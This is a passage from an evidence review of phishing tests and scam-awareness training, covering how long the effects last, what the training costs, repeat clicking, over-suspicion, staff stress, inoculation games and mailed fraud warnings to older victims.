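A reminder may also work by making people suspicious of everything, which the Swiss trial couldn't detect because it sent only fakes.

### How long the benefit lasts

The German tutorial lasted three to four hours and also covered passwords and general security. Attendance was compulsory, but the quiz was voluntary. Different employees took the quiz at each interval, so they could not improve by seeing the same screenshots again. The tutorial made people better at telling scams from legitimate messages (d′) without significantly changing how readily they called a message a scam (the response criterion), so they did not merely become more cautious.

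A smaller German study from 2022, *Phishing awareness and education* by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, used similar material in an online course. Students had to pass an exercise after each chapter before continuing. Of the 46 who started, only 16 provided usable results five months later. They saw the same screenshots in all three quizzes, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

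The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment with 515 student and staff volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009). Over 28 days, the researchers sent them seven simulated spear-phishing emails and three legitimate emails. Participants in the training groups saw a short lesson if they clicked on a training email.

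The table compares these results with other evidence on retention. Quizzes measure how well people can spot phishing when asked, while the other outcomes measure how they handle email without a prompt.

| Study | Outcome | Time since training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinheimer and colleagues | Quiz, d′ | Straight after, then 4, 6, 8 and 12 months | 2.13, then 1.60, 1.45, 1.39 and 1.55 (1.11 before training) |
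| Berens and colleagues | Quiz, d′ | Straight after, then 5 months | 2.66, then 2.47 (1.28 before training) |
| Zhang and colleagues, as cited by Ho and colleagues | Quiz | 1 month | Improvement gone |
| Other studies cited by Ho and colleagues | Quiz | 4 to 5 months | No better than before training |
| Portuguese internet provider, as cited by Blair and colleagues | Response to simulated phishing | 7 days | No significant loss since day 2 |
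| Carnegie Mellon, Blair and colleagues | Clicks on simulated phishing | 28 days | 24.5% with training, 44.2% without |
| Lain and colleagues, training page only | Repeat submission of a login | Within 6 weeks | 21.9% with training, 31.5% without |
| University of South Florida, feedback to everyone | Response to simulated phishing | Weeks to months | Benefit lasted for months |

Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the tutorial's effect wore off after six months, because from then on employees did not score significantly better than people had before training. But employees may still have benefited at six months, when d′ was 0.34 above the starting level, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.8. At four months, when the researchers counted the effect as still present, the difference was 0.49. The two results are too close, and the groups too small, to show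 that the effect changed between four and six months.

The scores seem to fall quickly at first and then level off. About half of the initial gain was gone within four months and two thirds within six. Employees tested a year after the tutorial, without any reminder, scored slightly higher than those tested at six months, probably because of random differences between the groups.

The quiz studies also disagree. Ho and colleagues cite research in which the benefit had disappeared by four or five months, while Reinheimer and colleagues still found a benefit at four months and Berens and colleagues at five. The courses were very different, and students in the Berens study had to work through exercises that took nearly two hours on average, including the reading. The benefit of phishing training probably doesn't last equally long after every course.

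There is less evidence on how long changes in behaviour last. At Carnegie Mellon, the training and control groups started with similar click rates (48.4% and 52.3%), so the gap of almost 20 points after 28 days is impressive. Participants clicked on genuine emails about as often with training as without it, which suggests that they had not just stopped clicking, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate increase in caution. But the participants had volunteered for a study about identity theft, and some of the researchers later helped found a company that sold the training. In the much larger San Diego trial, which involved ordinary employees, the average difference was only 1.7 points.

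People can remember how to spot phishing but stop watching for it. An employee who scores well on a quiz may still click on a phishing email that same month, because they knew to look for phishing during the quiz but have no such prompt when reading their email. Lain and colleagues spaced their test emails about two weeks apart because earlier research suggested that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts 10 to 30 days. If they are right that the benefit is mostly alertness, it could fade well before a quiz would show any loss of knowledge.

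### How often to remind people and what it costs

Security standards usually require a refresher once a year. Reinheimer and colleagues recommend one after six months, and Berens and colleagues agree. Much of the forgetting seems to happen early, so a first refresher at four to six months is a reasonable choice for retaining knowledge. However, the evidence doesn't show that six months is better than four or eight.

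It is also unclear how much a refresher adds. Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues reminded groups of employees with a text, a video, interactive examples or a shortened text. Right afterwards, the groups' average d′ ranged from 1.56 to 1.80, compared with 1.45 for colleagues who got no reminder. The researchers favoured the video and the interactive examples because six months later those groups still did significantly better than people had before the tutorial.

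That comparison counts any lasting effect of the tutorial as an effect of the reminders. A fairer comparison is with employees who took the tutorial a year earlier and had no reminder, whose d′ was 1.55. The video group scored 1.77 and the interactive group 1.96, but these groups had only 17 and 12 people. When the researchers also included people whose two quizzes they could not match, the scores were 1.73 and 1.69. The reminders may have helped a little, but the study was too small to show it.

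Short reminders at least take little time. The state office has about 2,200 employees, so a tutorial of three to four hours for all of them takes 6,600 to 8,800 working hours. A ten-minute refresher takes about 370. The shortened text took people just over three minutes, or about 120 hours for the whole office, and its readers scored 1.56, almost the same as the 1.61 of those who read the full text. That difference of 0.05 is a poor reason to spend three times as long on the full text, though Reinheimer and colleagues rejected the short version because its improvement on the pre-tutorial score was not statistically significant.

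The annual course in San Diego took 35 to 40 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. For the 19,789 employees in the trial, that is 11,500 to 13,200 hours a year, roughly the working time of six or seven full-time staff. Yet employees who had recently taken the course clicked phishing links about as often as those who were overdue to retake it.

Keeping people alert may require much more frequent contact. At Carnegie Mellon, people who saw a second lesson after two weeks clicked less over the following week than those who had seen only one. A monthly message that took each person a minute to read would take up about 440 hours of staff time a year at the German office. The San Diego trial did not test such frequent contact, because most employees saw no lesson in any given month.

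Employers might also lengthen the gaps between reminders over time. *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* (Luo) compared three training schedules among more than 8,000 employees over eight months and reports that expanding intervals produced the best long-term retention. That fits the rapid early loss in the German quiz, but Luo's summary gives no figures, so an employer can't tell whether the improvement would justify changing the schedule.

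Organisations can remind people about phishing without tricking them. Lain and colleagues propose moving the teaching into separate sessions and replacing surprise tests with drills, in which people practise reporting an email that is labelled as a phishing exercise. They compare this to fire drills, which organisations now usually schedule in advance. Their trial did not include such a drill.

### Lures the lesson did not cover

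An employee who learns to recognise a fake parcel notice has gained little if the next scam is a fake invoice. Psychologists call applying a lesson to a new situation "transfer". They distinguish near transfer, to a similar situation, from far transfer, to a very different one.

The evidence for near transfer is fairly good. The simulated emails at Carnegie Mellon covered subjects from password changes to volunteering, and people with training clicked less on emails whose stories they had not seen before. The three emails in the Swiss trial also differed. But every fake email in both studies linked to a page that asked for a login, so the same advice about links applied throughout.

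Far transfer is harder to judge. Rozema and Davis graded their emails by difficulty, but a difficult lure may not be unfamiliar, and each employee received only one email. A proper test would teach randomly chosen employees about one kind of scam and, some weeks later, send them another kind mixed with genuine messages.

Results from Berens and colleagues suggest that some skills last much longer than others, even when the examples are familiar. Before the course, students caught 66% of emails whose links led to an address unrelated to the supposed sender. They caught all of them both right after the course and five months later. When the address differed from the real one by a letter or two, such as "vodafon.de", they caught 46% before the course, 71% right after it and only 42% at five months. After five months, the students could still apply a rule about where the company's name should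 appear in an address, but they were again overlooking small misspellings.

The students also showed no visible improvement on a phishing email that had no link or attachment. It confirmed the cancellation of a phone contract and asked the reader to reply with personal and bank details if this was a mistake. Before the course, 14 of the 16 students recognised it as phishing. Straight afterwards 13 did, and five months later 12 did, though a change of two people could easily be chance. The course lasted nearly two hours and included a warning about requests of this kind, but much of it was about web addresses and attachments.

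## The side effects of phishing tests and training

Phishing tests deceive people at work, tell some of them that they failed and take up everyone's time. These drawbacks could outweigh the benefit of a lesson that teaches little. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees assigned to a training page fell for more simulated phishing emails than employees who were not. Researchers have proposed several ways tests and training could backfire, some better supported by evidence than others.

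### Why people who click once click again

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues analysed the records of a large research university that sent simulated phishing emails to 19,341 employees between June 2016 and February 2020. The university ran 17 campaigns, and the average employee received about ten emails. Anyone who clicked went straight to a teaching page. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked.

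The same gap could appear even if the lesson had no effect, so it doesn't prove that the lesson backfired. If a tenth of the staff consistently clicked on 40% of test emails and the rest on 7%, the careless tenth would make up a large share of those who clicked on any one test. As a result, 19.8% of those who clicked on one test would click on the next, compared with 9.2% of those who didn't, which is almost exactly what the university saw.

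Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these lasting differences between people from the effect of clicking and seeing the lesson. Comparing each person's behaviour after a click with the same person's behaviour at other times makes clicks seem to prevent later clicks, even when nobody changes. Suppose someone clicked on two emails out of ten. Of the other nine emails, they clicked on one if we start from an email they clicked on, but two if we start from one they ignored. In this study, the method gave the implausible result that a click makes the next click 8.8 percentage points less likely.

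The researchers instead adjusted for lasting differences between people by controlling for whether each person had clicked on their first recorded email and for characteristics such as department and job status. They also adjusted for recent history by weighting the data so that people who clicked on an email resembled those who didn't in their earlier clicks and reports.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Increase in the chance of clicking on the next email |
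|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Recent history | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Adjusting for both gives a larger effect than adjusting for lasting differences alone because the combined estimate uses a looser model of individual differences. Standard software could not combine the weights with the stricter model. Hydari and colleagues treat 7.1 points as their main estimate but also as a plausible upper limit, with 1.4 as a cautious lower limit. They also say that 85% to 90% of the apparent effect may come from lasting differences, but that figure is based on the lower limit. Using the upper limit would give about 39%.

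Even at the upper limit of 7.1 points, the overall harm would be fairly modest, because the effect applies only to people who clicked last time. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails, so the next click rate would rise by about 0.9 points. An effect of 1.4 points would raise it by less than 0.2 points.

Hydari and colleagues suspect that the tests embolden people, because those who click see a friendly web page and nothing bad happens. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were 8.0 points more likely to click next time, compared with 6.9 points for those who left within ten seconds. But employees chose how long to stay, so this small difference could reflect differences between the people rather than an effect of the page. The effect was 11.1 points when the next email used the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or authority, and 4.1 points when it shared none of them. Emboldening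 could explain this gap, but so could some people always being susceptible to urgent requests.

The effect seems to depend on what the page says. With the plainest pages, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 points. The increase fell to 1.3 points when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut that the email had exploited, and to 0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the page also urged people to report suspicious messages. Pages that pointed out the suspicious features of the email, a very common kind of lesson, made repeat clicking slightly more likely.

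An employer could rewrite its page cheaply, but the university did not assign these pages at random. It used the emotional explanation only after emails that played on curiosity, and those emails led to less repeat clicking regardless of the page. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but 17 campaigns are too few to separate the effect of a page's wording from the effect of the rest of its campaign.

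A more basic limit is that everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the records can't show whether the click or the lesson caused any harm. They also can't show how people would have behaved without tests, or whether a temporary pressure, such as a busy term, made someone click twice in a row. They do show that a list of repeat clickers is poor evidence that training has failed. Randomised trials are a better guide to the effect of the page itself, and of those described earlier, only the 15-month trial found that it did harm. Emboldening is plausible but unproven. The university could test it by randomly showing the plain page to half of those who click and the fuller one to the rest.

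### Mistaking the lesson for protection

A training page appears just when a real attack would have succeeded, so people can easily mistake it for protection. Lain and colleagues report that in the questionnaire after the 15-month trial, 40% of those who remembered the page chose the statement "the company is protecting me from bad emails". But that is true of any company with a spam filter, so choosing the statement doesn't prove that someone misunderstood the page.

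In interviews after the Swiss trial, some employees said they had thought that at least one of the test emails was a real attack and that the page had stopped it. One told Lain and colleagues that they had taken the page for "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Another had fallen for two of the three tests and was still sure they had never received a real phishing email at work. Someone who believes this may treat a real phishing email as another harmless test.

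Neither study measured whether people with these beliefs clicked more often, and the Swiss page reduced repeat failures even though some employees misunderstood it. Still, employers can easily prevent the misunderstanding by stating on the page that nothing blocked the email and that a real attacker would now have the employee's password.

### Treating genuine messages as scams

Training can also make people too suspicious. The evidence comes mostly from experiments smaller than the large workplace trials, which sent only fakes.

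Embrey and Kaivanto (2022), in *Many phish in the C*, randomly assigned 332 students at Lancaster University to one of three short online courses. One was the university's standard ten-minute module on spotting phishing. Another taught students to interrupt their automatic handling of email, and the third to resist emotional impulses. All the students then judged six emails, two of them genuine. The table gives discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c), calculated from the average rates.

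| Course | Scams recognised | Genuine emails recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 54.9% | 48.6% | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Interrupting routine | 61.4% | 64.5% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Resisting impulses | 60.1% | 48.2% | 0.21 | −0.15 |

After the standard module, students rejected more than half of the genuine emails and did barely better than guessing. Students who learned to interrupt their routine recognised 16 percentage points more of the genuine emails, with no sign that they missed more scams, so they were better at telling real emails from scams and not just less cautious. Yet they were less confident that they could spot phishing in real life.

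The experiment had no untrained group, so it doesn't prove that the standard module made anyone too suspicious. Many people would also reasonably distrust emails like the two genuine ones it used, an e-card and a Facebook notification. In the workplace study *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, staff practising their skills reported 68.8% of malicious messages but also 32.6% of harmless professional networking messages. Those false alarms would be a problem in a busy office, but they may have been just as common before the training.

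The evidence on what makes people more suspicious is better. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports laboratory experiments that varied the share of phishing in the practice emails from 25% to 75%. This share affected how readily people called later emails phishing, while the kind of feedback they received affected how well they could tell phishing from genuine emails. People who practise mostly on fakes probably come to expect them. Fear has a similar effect. Zhuo and colleagues describe a study by Canfield and colleagues in which people called more emails phishing when the consequences of a mistake were worse. They avoided more scams but also rejected more genuine messages.

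Lessons on manipulation can backfire in another way, because honest people also use authority and deadlines. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, an experiment on training people through a voice assistant, one participant rejected a genuine email because it came from the mayor's office. The participant had learned that scammers use authority and took any sign of it as proof of a scam. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a similar problem with a game meant to help people recognise fake news, which often makes them more sceptical of headlines in general but usually no better at telling true from false.

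Training doesn't always make people more cautious, however. The German tutorial described earlier improved discrimination (d′) without significantly changing how readily people judged something to be phishing (c). In *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, people given mindfulness training were better at telling phishing from genuine email than people taught rules, and were also more cautious. Their advantage in discrimination faded about as fast as the benefit of learning rules. In the same experiment, people who kept practising after they had mastered the material were more cautious and fell for fewer fakes, as they would if they had only become more suspicious.

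### Stress, shame and lost trust

Some phishing tests have caused public anger. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus, then told those who responded that they had failed a phishing test. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a test email announcing a case of Ebola on campus. Both organisations apologised. A realistic test needs a subject that people care about, but a false health warning may also make people doubt real warnings.

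Circumstances can make a phishing test more hurtful. ITPro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* discusses a test at a train operator where some staff had caught COVID-19 at work and one had died. Tests can also cause trouble without reaching the news. During the 15-month trial, the company cancelled a fake email in its chief executive's name because it was causing confusion.

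These cases involved badly chosen lures, so they don't show how an ordinary test affects people. For *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues surveyed employees of a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 workers, including 309 who had just clicked on a simulated phishing email and 99 who had just reported one. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who clicked rated their current stress at 5.40, compared with 3.39 for those who reported the email. Those who clicked were also less confident that they could deal with phishing (3.56 against 4.1 out of 5).

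Failing the test seems to have caused little stress. The people who clicked were no more stressed than on an average working day, which they rated at 5.50 for stress. Those who reported the email were much calmer than on an average day, which they rated at 4.81, perhaps because they had just seen a message congratulating them. When asked directly, people who clicked did say they felt more stressed than before, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

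The lower confidence is also hard to interpret. Schöps and colleagues had no measurements from before the test, so people with less confidence may already have been more likely to click. Some loss of confidence may even be useful if people had overestimated their ability to spot phishing. But the harm was serious for a few people. One employee wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company". An average can hide reactions like this, and only 5.4% of those who clicked or reported answered the survey.

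Most employees who gave an opinion favoured the tests, though that isn't evidence that the tests work. Of the 268 who answered the survey's open questions, 83.6% called the campaign effective, and more than half of the 21 people interviewed wanted more frequent tests. The Swiss interviews were mostly positive too, though the company had run tests for years and the interviewees had volunteered. KnowBe4, which sells phishing tests, reports in *Breaking the Stigma* that 90% of employees in its survey viewed them positively.

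The evidence on trust is thinner. ITPro says that German researchers found that phishing tests damage trust and self-confidence, but Schöps and colleagues, writing later, still describe both effects as hypotheses. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, a guide for employers, warns that punishment can lead to stress and distrust. It also advises against secret tests because they make people feel watched and turn the security team into an enemy. This advice is sensible, but many of the employees Schöps and colleagues interviewed thought that nobody should discuss a campaign while it was running, because people would stop being alert.

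### What an avoided click costs

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice may be behaving rationally, because following it takes everyone's time but protects only the few who would otherwise have been harmed. An employer can apply the same reasoning to phishing tests by comparing the hours they take with the clicks they prevent.

An employer that sends each of its 10,000 staff one test a month sends 120,000 emails a year. If people spend 15 seconds on each email, the tests take up 500 hours of their time. If 10% of the emails lead to a click and a one-minute lesson, that adds 200 hours. If running the programme takes another 800 hours, the total is 1,500 hours a year.

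If the lessons reduce clicks on real phishing by 1.7 percentage points, the average difference in San Diego, the cost of each avoided click depends on how many real phishing emails get past the filters.

| Real phishing emails per employee each year | Clicks avoided | Staff time per avoided click |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 8.8 hours |
| 10 | 1,700 | 53 minutes |

Most clicks do not lead to a serious incident. If one in a hundred does, preventing an incident takes about 880 hours in the first case and 88 in the second. Either could be worth spending to avoid a major breach, but 880 hours is about half a year of one person's work, and the employer might prevent more incidents by spending that time on better technical defences.

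The result depends on what the employer counts. A compulsory 36-minute annual course would add 6,000 hours. If it prevented no further clicks, the total in the first case would rise to 44 hours per avoided click. False alarms could take up more time than the tests themselves. If each employee gets 5,000 genuine emails a year, and extra suspicion adds three minutes to one in a thousand of them, the employer loses 2,500 hours. Choosing and buying a phishing simulation also takes staff time. Brunken and colleagues followed one organisation through this process in 2023 and estimated that the time was worth at least €50,000.

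Supporters of phishing tests reply that the calculation leaves out some benefits. Knowing that a test may arrive could keep everyone alert, including people who never click. The San Diego figure would not include this benefit because the control group also received tests. To measure it, an employer could leave a random half of its staff untested for a year and then send everyone the same simulated email.

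Tests also help an employer estimate its risk, but that doesn't require testing everyone every month. About 900 randomly chosen recipients are enough to estimate a click rate of around 10% to within two percentage points. A single email measures susceptibility to only one kind of trick, as Embrey and Kaivanto point out, so an employer would need to send several different lures. With 10,000 staff, sending five lures, each to a separate group of 900, would take 4,500 emails a year instead of 120,000, and more than half of the staff would receive no test.

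## Teaching the public to recognise scams

Banks and government agencies can offer the public a lesson on scams, but unlike employers, they can't make people take it or send them test emails to see who clicks. They also rarely find out whether those who took the lesson lost less money. Consumer scams differ from workplace ones too, in that the victims have often sent the money themselves.

The people who most need a lesson may be the hardest to reach. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) points out that much American fraud education is online, while about a quarter of people over 65 don't use the internet. Agencies also hand out leaflets at libraries and senior centres, but isolated people seldom go there. Courses such as Seniors Against Scams, described in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), also take place in senior centres. Research by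 the FINRA Foundation, a US investor-education charity, links loneliness to a higher risk of responding to scams and losing money.

Few organisations test whether their teaching works. The US Postal Inspection Service spent more than $50 million over ten years on consumer fraud protection, including billboards, home visits and a television series, but had no systematic way to evaluate the results.

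### A three-minute lesson on investment fraud

A short lesson can change how people judge an investment offer. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested one on 1,976 US adults from a nationally representative panel. They randomly assigned people to a three-minute video about five techniques that fraudsters use, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The techniques included promising huge returns and pressing people to act quickly. Participants then saw two fraudulent offers and a genuine one, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest if they had the money.

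Without a lesson, people found the fraudulent offers slightly more attractive than the genuine one (5.41 against 5.14). The average rating of the fraudulent offers fell to 3.03 with the text lesson and 3.21 with the video. Ratings of the genuine offer fell much less, to 4.51 and 4.80, so people seem to have learned to tell the offers apart as well as becoming a little warier. But the only genuine offer came word for word from a large brokerage firm, so the experiment can't show how people would treat an honest company that used a hard sell.

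Six months later, 1,780 of the participants judged the same offers and three new ones. Those who had received a single lesson were no better at spotting fraud than those who had received none. Half of the people in the lesson groups had also received a reminder after three months, which was the version of the lesson they hadn't yet seen. Those who got the reminder were still less interested in the fraudulent offers, and no less interested in the genuine ones.

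But the reminder may not have made the lesson more durable. People who received it had last seen the material three months before the final test, and the others six months before. Burke and colleagues tested nobody three months after the first lesson, so its effect might last that long without a reminder. Either way, an organisation that wants lasting results would have to keep repeating the lesson.

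The benefits were greatest for people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. Among people with less of either, those who received only the text worried less about losing money on the fraudulent offers six months later than similar people who received no lesson. The text had this effect and the video did not, which is a reason to be careful with leaflets.

### Inoculation and the ShieldUp! game

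Burke and colleagues described manipulation to people, while psychological inoculation also exposes them to a weakened form of it so that they recognise the real thing later. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. An inoculation lesson warns people that someone will try to manipulate them, then shows them a mild example and explains what is wrong with it. In a game about scams, a player might agree to a small request from a fake recruiter, watch the requests grow, and then learn how the technique works. Supporters hope that someone who has seen the technique in a job scam will also notice it in a loan scam.

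*ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile game of this kind in a randomised trial with 3,000 people in India. One group played it for about 15 minutes, another spent about 10 minutes on awareness videos and safety tips, and a control group played an unrelated game. Before and after, participants judged five scams and five genuine situations, which they clicked through as they would on a phone.

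People who played ShieldUp! became better at spotting scams than either of the other groups, and were still better 21 days later. Both the game and the awareness material made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback and shopping discounts, but that suspicion had faded by the follow-up.

The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first test, though it would be an excellent result if people kept the skill and the suspicion faded. Roy and colleagues recontacted only the two groups that had been taught something. The two versions of the test used the same storylines, so practice could explain some of the lasting improvement, and without the control group we can't tell how much. The report also describes the game's effect as "moderate" without giving a figure.

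### The dispute over what inoculation teaches

Researchers have studied inoculation far more with fake news than with scams, and they disagree about whether it helps people tell real content from fake. The best-known example is a game called Bad News, in which players attract followers by spreading misinformation. Afterwards, they rate fake headlines as less reliable. Early evaluations counted this as success, but players would also give lower ratings if they had become more suspicious of all headlines.

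*Re-examining the bad news game* sets out the critics' case. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the available data using a method based on signal detection. For each level of caution on the rating scale, they plotted how often people accepted true headlines against how often they accepted fake ones. The curve shifts if a game makes people better at telling true headlines from fake ones, but people only move along it if the game just makes them more cautious. In all but two cases, players became more cautious without getting better at telling true from fake.

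Both exceptions had problems. In one, the true headlines were so well known that people already rated them near the top of the scale before playing. The other involved 1,002 Indian adults and found a moderate improvement (Cohen's d of 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination or caution. Their experiment was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed a small one.

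Supporters of inoculation answered with a larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covered 33 experiments and 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the meta-analysis, also co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News and advised the ShieldUp! team.

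The two analyses may be less contradictory than they look. The critics concentrated on Bad News, while Simchon and colleagues included other games and videos. An analysis of 37,000 people can also detect an improvement too small for the earlier experiments to find. Feedback after the game may matter as well. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises that told players whether their judgements were right. In one experiment with 2,558 people, discrimination improved very slightly (d of 0.06), but only with the exercises.

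Inoculation therefore probably improves discrimination a little on average, though a particular game may not. There is also little evidence on how long any improvement lasts. Of the 42 studies in another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), 35 measured the effect immediately. Mistaken distrust also does more harm with scams than with headlines, because someone who ignores a genuine fraud alert from their bank may lose money.

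### A lesson that made people suspicious

One recent trial with older adults found the problem that critics of inoculation describe. In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) randomly divided 106 younger adults (average age 20) and 108 older adults (average age 70) into three groups. One group read a list of common signs of a scam, such as a wrong address, misspellings, urgency, and requests to click a link or give sensitive information. A second group read the list and practised finding the signs in three scam emails. The control group saw the same three emails without a lesson. Everyone judged 24 emails beforehand and 24 new ones immediately afterwards, half of them scams.

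The table combines both age groups. Discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c) are calculated from the average rates.

| Group | Scams recognised | Genuine emails recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, before | 70% | 65% | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| Control, after | 67% | 63% | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| List of signs, before | 74% | 60% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| List of signs, after | 80% | 54% | 0.94 | −0.37 |
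| List and practice, before | 70% | 59% | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| List and practice, after | 81% | 46% | 0.78 | −0.49 |

People who practised caught more scams, but they also rejected more than half of the genuine emails. Their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. They became more confident, but when they judged genuine emails, those who felt surer of an answer were more likely to be wrong.

Alberts and colleagues see the extra caution as useful. They compare it to airport security, where searching a harmless bag is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one. The comparison works if people check suspicious messages, as airport staff check bags, but it works less well if they delete them.

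The older participants were no worse than the younger ones at telling scams from genuine emails, and the lessons had similar effects on both groups' ability to do this and on their caution. But the older adults had signed up for online research, so the trial probably missed many of the isolated people fraud agencies worry about most.

A similar lesson has produced better results. DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2022) found that an interactive tutorial on imposter scams made people better at recognising fraudulent messages and, to a lesser extent, genuine ones. After two to three weeks, the improvement had shrunk for fraudulent messages but not for genuine ones. Alberts and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier work by Robb and Wendel, so the difference in results may come from details such as which signs the lesson taught and which emails people judged.

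### Looking for signs or following a rule

Some signs in the list, such as links and deadlines, are poor evidence of a scam because they are also common in genuine emails. Misspellings are better evidence when they appear, but scammers can now easily remove them with language models.

With a rule about what to do, people don't have to judge whether a message is genuine. One example is "If your bank calls about your account, hang up and call the number on your card". A similar rule could have protected the home buyers who wired $449,000 to a fraudster.

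To follow a rule, people must notice that it applies, remember it while frightened, and stick to it when the caller gives a convincing reason not to hang up. They also need an independent source to check with. Someone who hears about an investment from a new friend online has no equivalent of the phone number on a bank card, and may check with the friend instead.

When a scam imitates a relative's voice, teaching people a rule to follow looks more promising than teaching them signs to listen for. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to scam scripts and judged whether the voice was human or AI-generated. The findings suggest that the signs they use no longer match what the technology can do. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over, who often relied on people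 they trusted to help them detect scams. An agreement to call a particular relative before sending money would turn that habit into a rule. However, neither study tested any training.

None of the trials described here has compared teaching people the signs of a scam with teaching them rules to follow. ShieldUp! teaches players both to recognise false claims of authority and to check such claims through official channels, so its results can't show which advice helped. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, tested two approaches with small businesses in Nigeria, but these were a set of lessons and a technical way to authenticate messages.

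To compare teaching signs with teaching rules, a bank could randomly assign volunteers to learn one or the other. Some weeks later, it could make genuine calls and harmless imitation scam calls to them, and record who gave away information and who called back. Calls would be a better test than a quiz, because people can know a rule and still fail to follow it.

### From test scores to money

The experiments so far measured people's judgements of sample messages or offers. None checked whether people with better scores went on to lose less money to scams. The link is probably weak, because people taking a test know that some of the examples are fake, they have no money at stake, and nobody has spent months gaining their trust.

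*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* reports a more realistic test. Researchers contacted older people on behalf of a fictitious government agency about a possible breach of their retirement benefit accounts. Most (68.5%) did not engage, and 15.1% engaged but seemed suspicious. The other 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. Scam awareness, cognition and financial literacy were all associated with vulnerability. Knowledge may therefore help protect people, but this result doesn't show that teaching it would prevent losses, and the experiment did not involve payments.

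The trial by Langton and colleagues measured whether mailed warnings reduced payments to scammers. US postal inspectors intercept envelopes on their way to known scammers, many of whom run fake lotteries or pose as psychics. The researchers randomly divided the return addresses of people who had sent money into three groups, with 2,253 usable addresses in all. One group received a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer and how to spot scams. Another received the same letter, a brochure and four more mailings two weeks apart. The control group received nothing. Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted another payment from 28.6% of addresses in the control group, 26.2% of those that received one letter and 23.5% of those that received the full campaign.

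The difference for the single letter could easily be due to chance. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five-point difference for the full campaign was statistically significant (p = 0.029). That is an 18% reduction in the share of addresses that paid again, although *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) gives 22.4%.

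The reduction in money lost may have been smaller. Three-quarters of the addresses belonged to people who also appeared in older records seized from scammers. The table shows how often these long-term victims paid again.

| Payments intercepted in four months | No mailings | Full campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| One | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Two or more | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The campaign seems to have stopped some people who would have paid once, but the share who paid repeatedly was the same. In the seized records of nearly 1.4 million victims of four mail scams, most of the money came from repeat payers, with the 9% who had paid more than 20 times supplying 62% of it. The pattern in the table is only suggestive, because Langton and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the number of payments, and inspectors may have missed some envelopes.

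The campaign may also have worked less well for people who live alone. A quarter of the households answered a survey. Among respondents living with a partner, 20.0% paid again after the full campaign, compared with 37.5% in the control group. Among those living alone, 46.2% paid again after the full campaign, compared with 38.2% in the control group. Each of these groups had only 35 to 89 people, so the difference may not be real. If it is, a warning may work better when someone else at home can reinforce it.

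The trial can't show how long the protection lasts. The last mailing went out in early May 2023, and monitoring ended that July, when the contractor post at the New York airport facility that intercepted the envelopes fell vacant. In *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, Langton and DeLiema (2025) also call for tests on people who have not yet fallen for a scam, and on scams that arrive by phone, text or social media. They suggest that warnings may work best when they arrive through the same channel as the scam.

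## How AI-written messages change the odds

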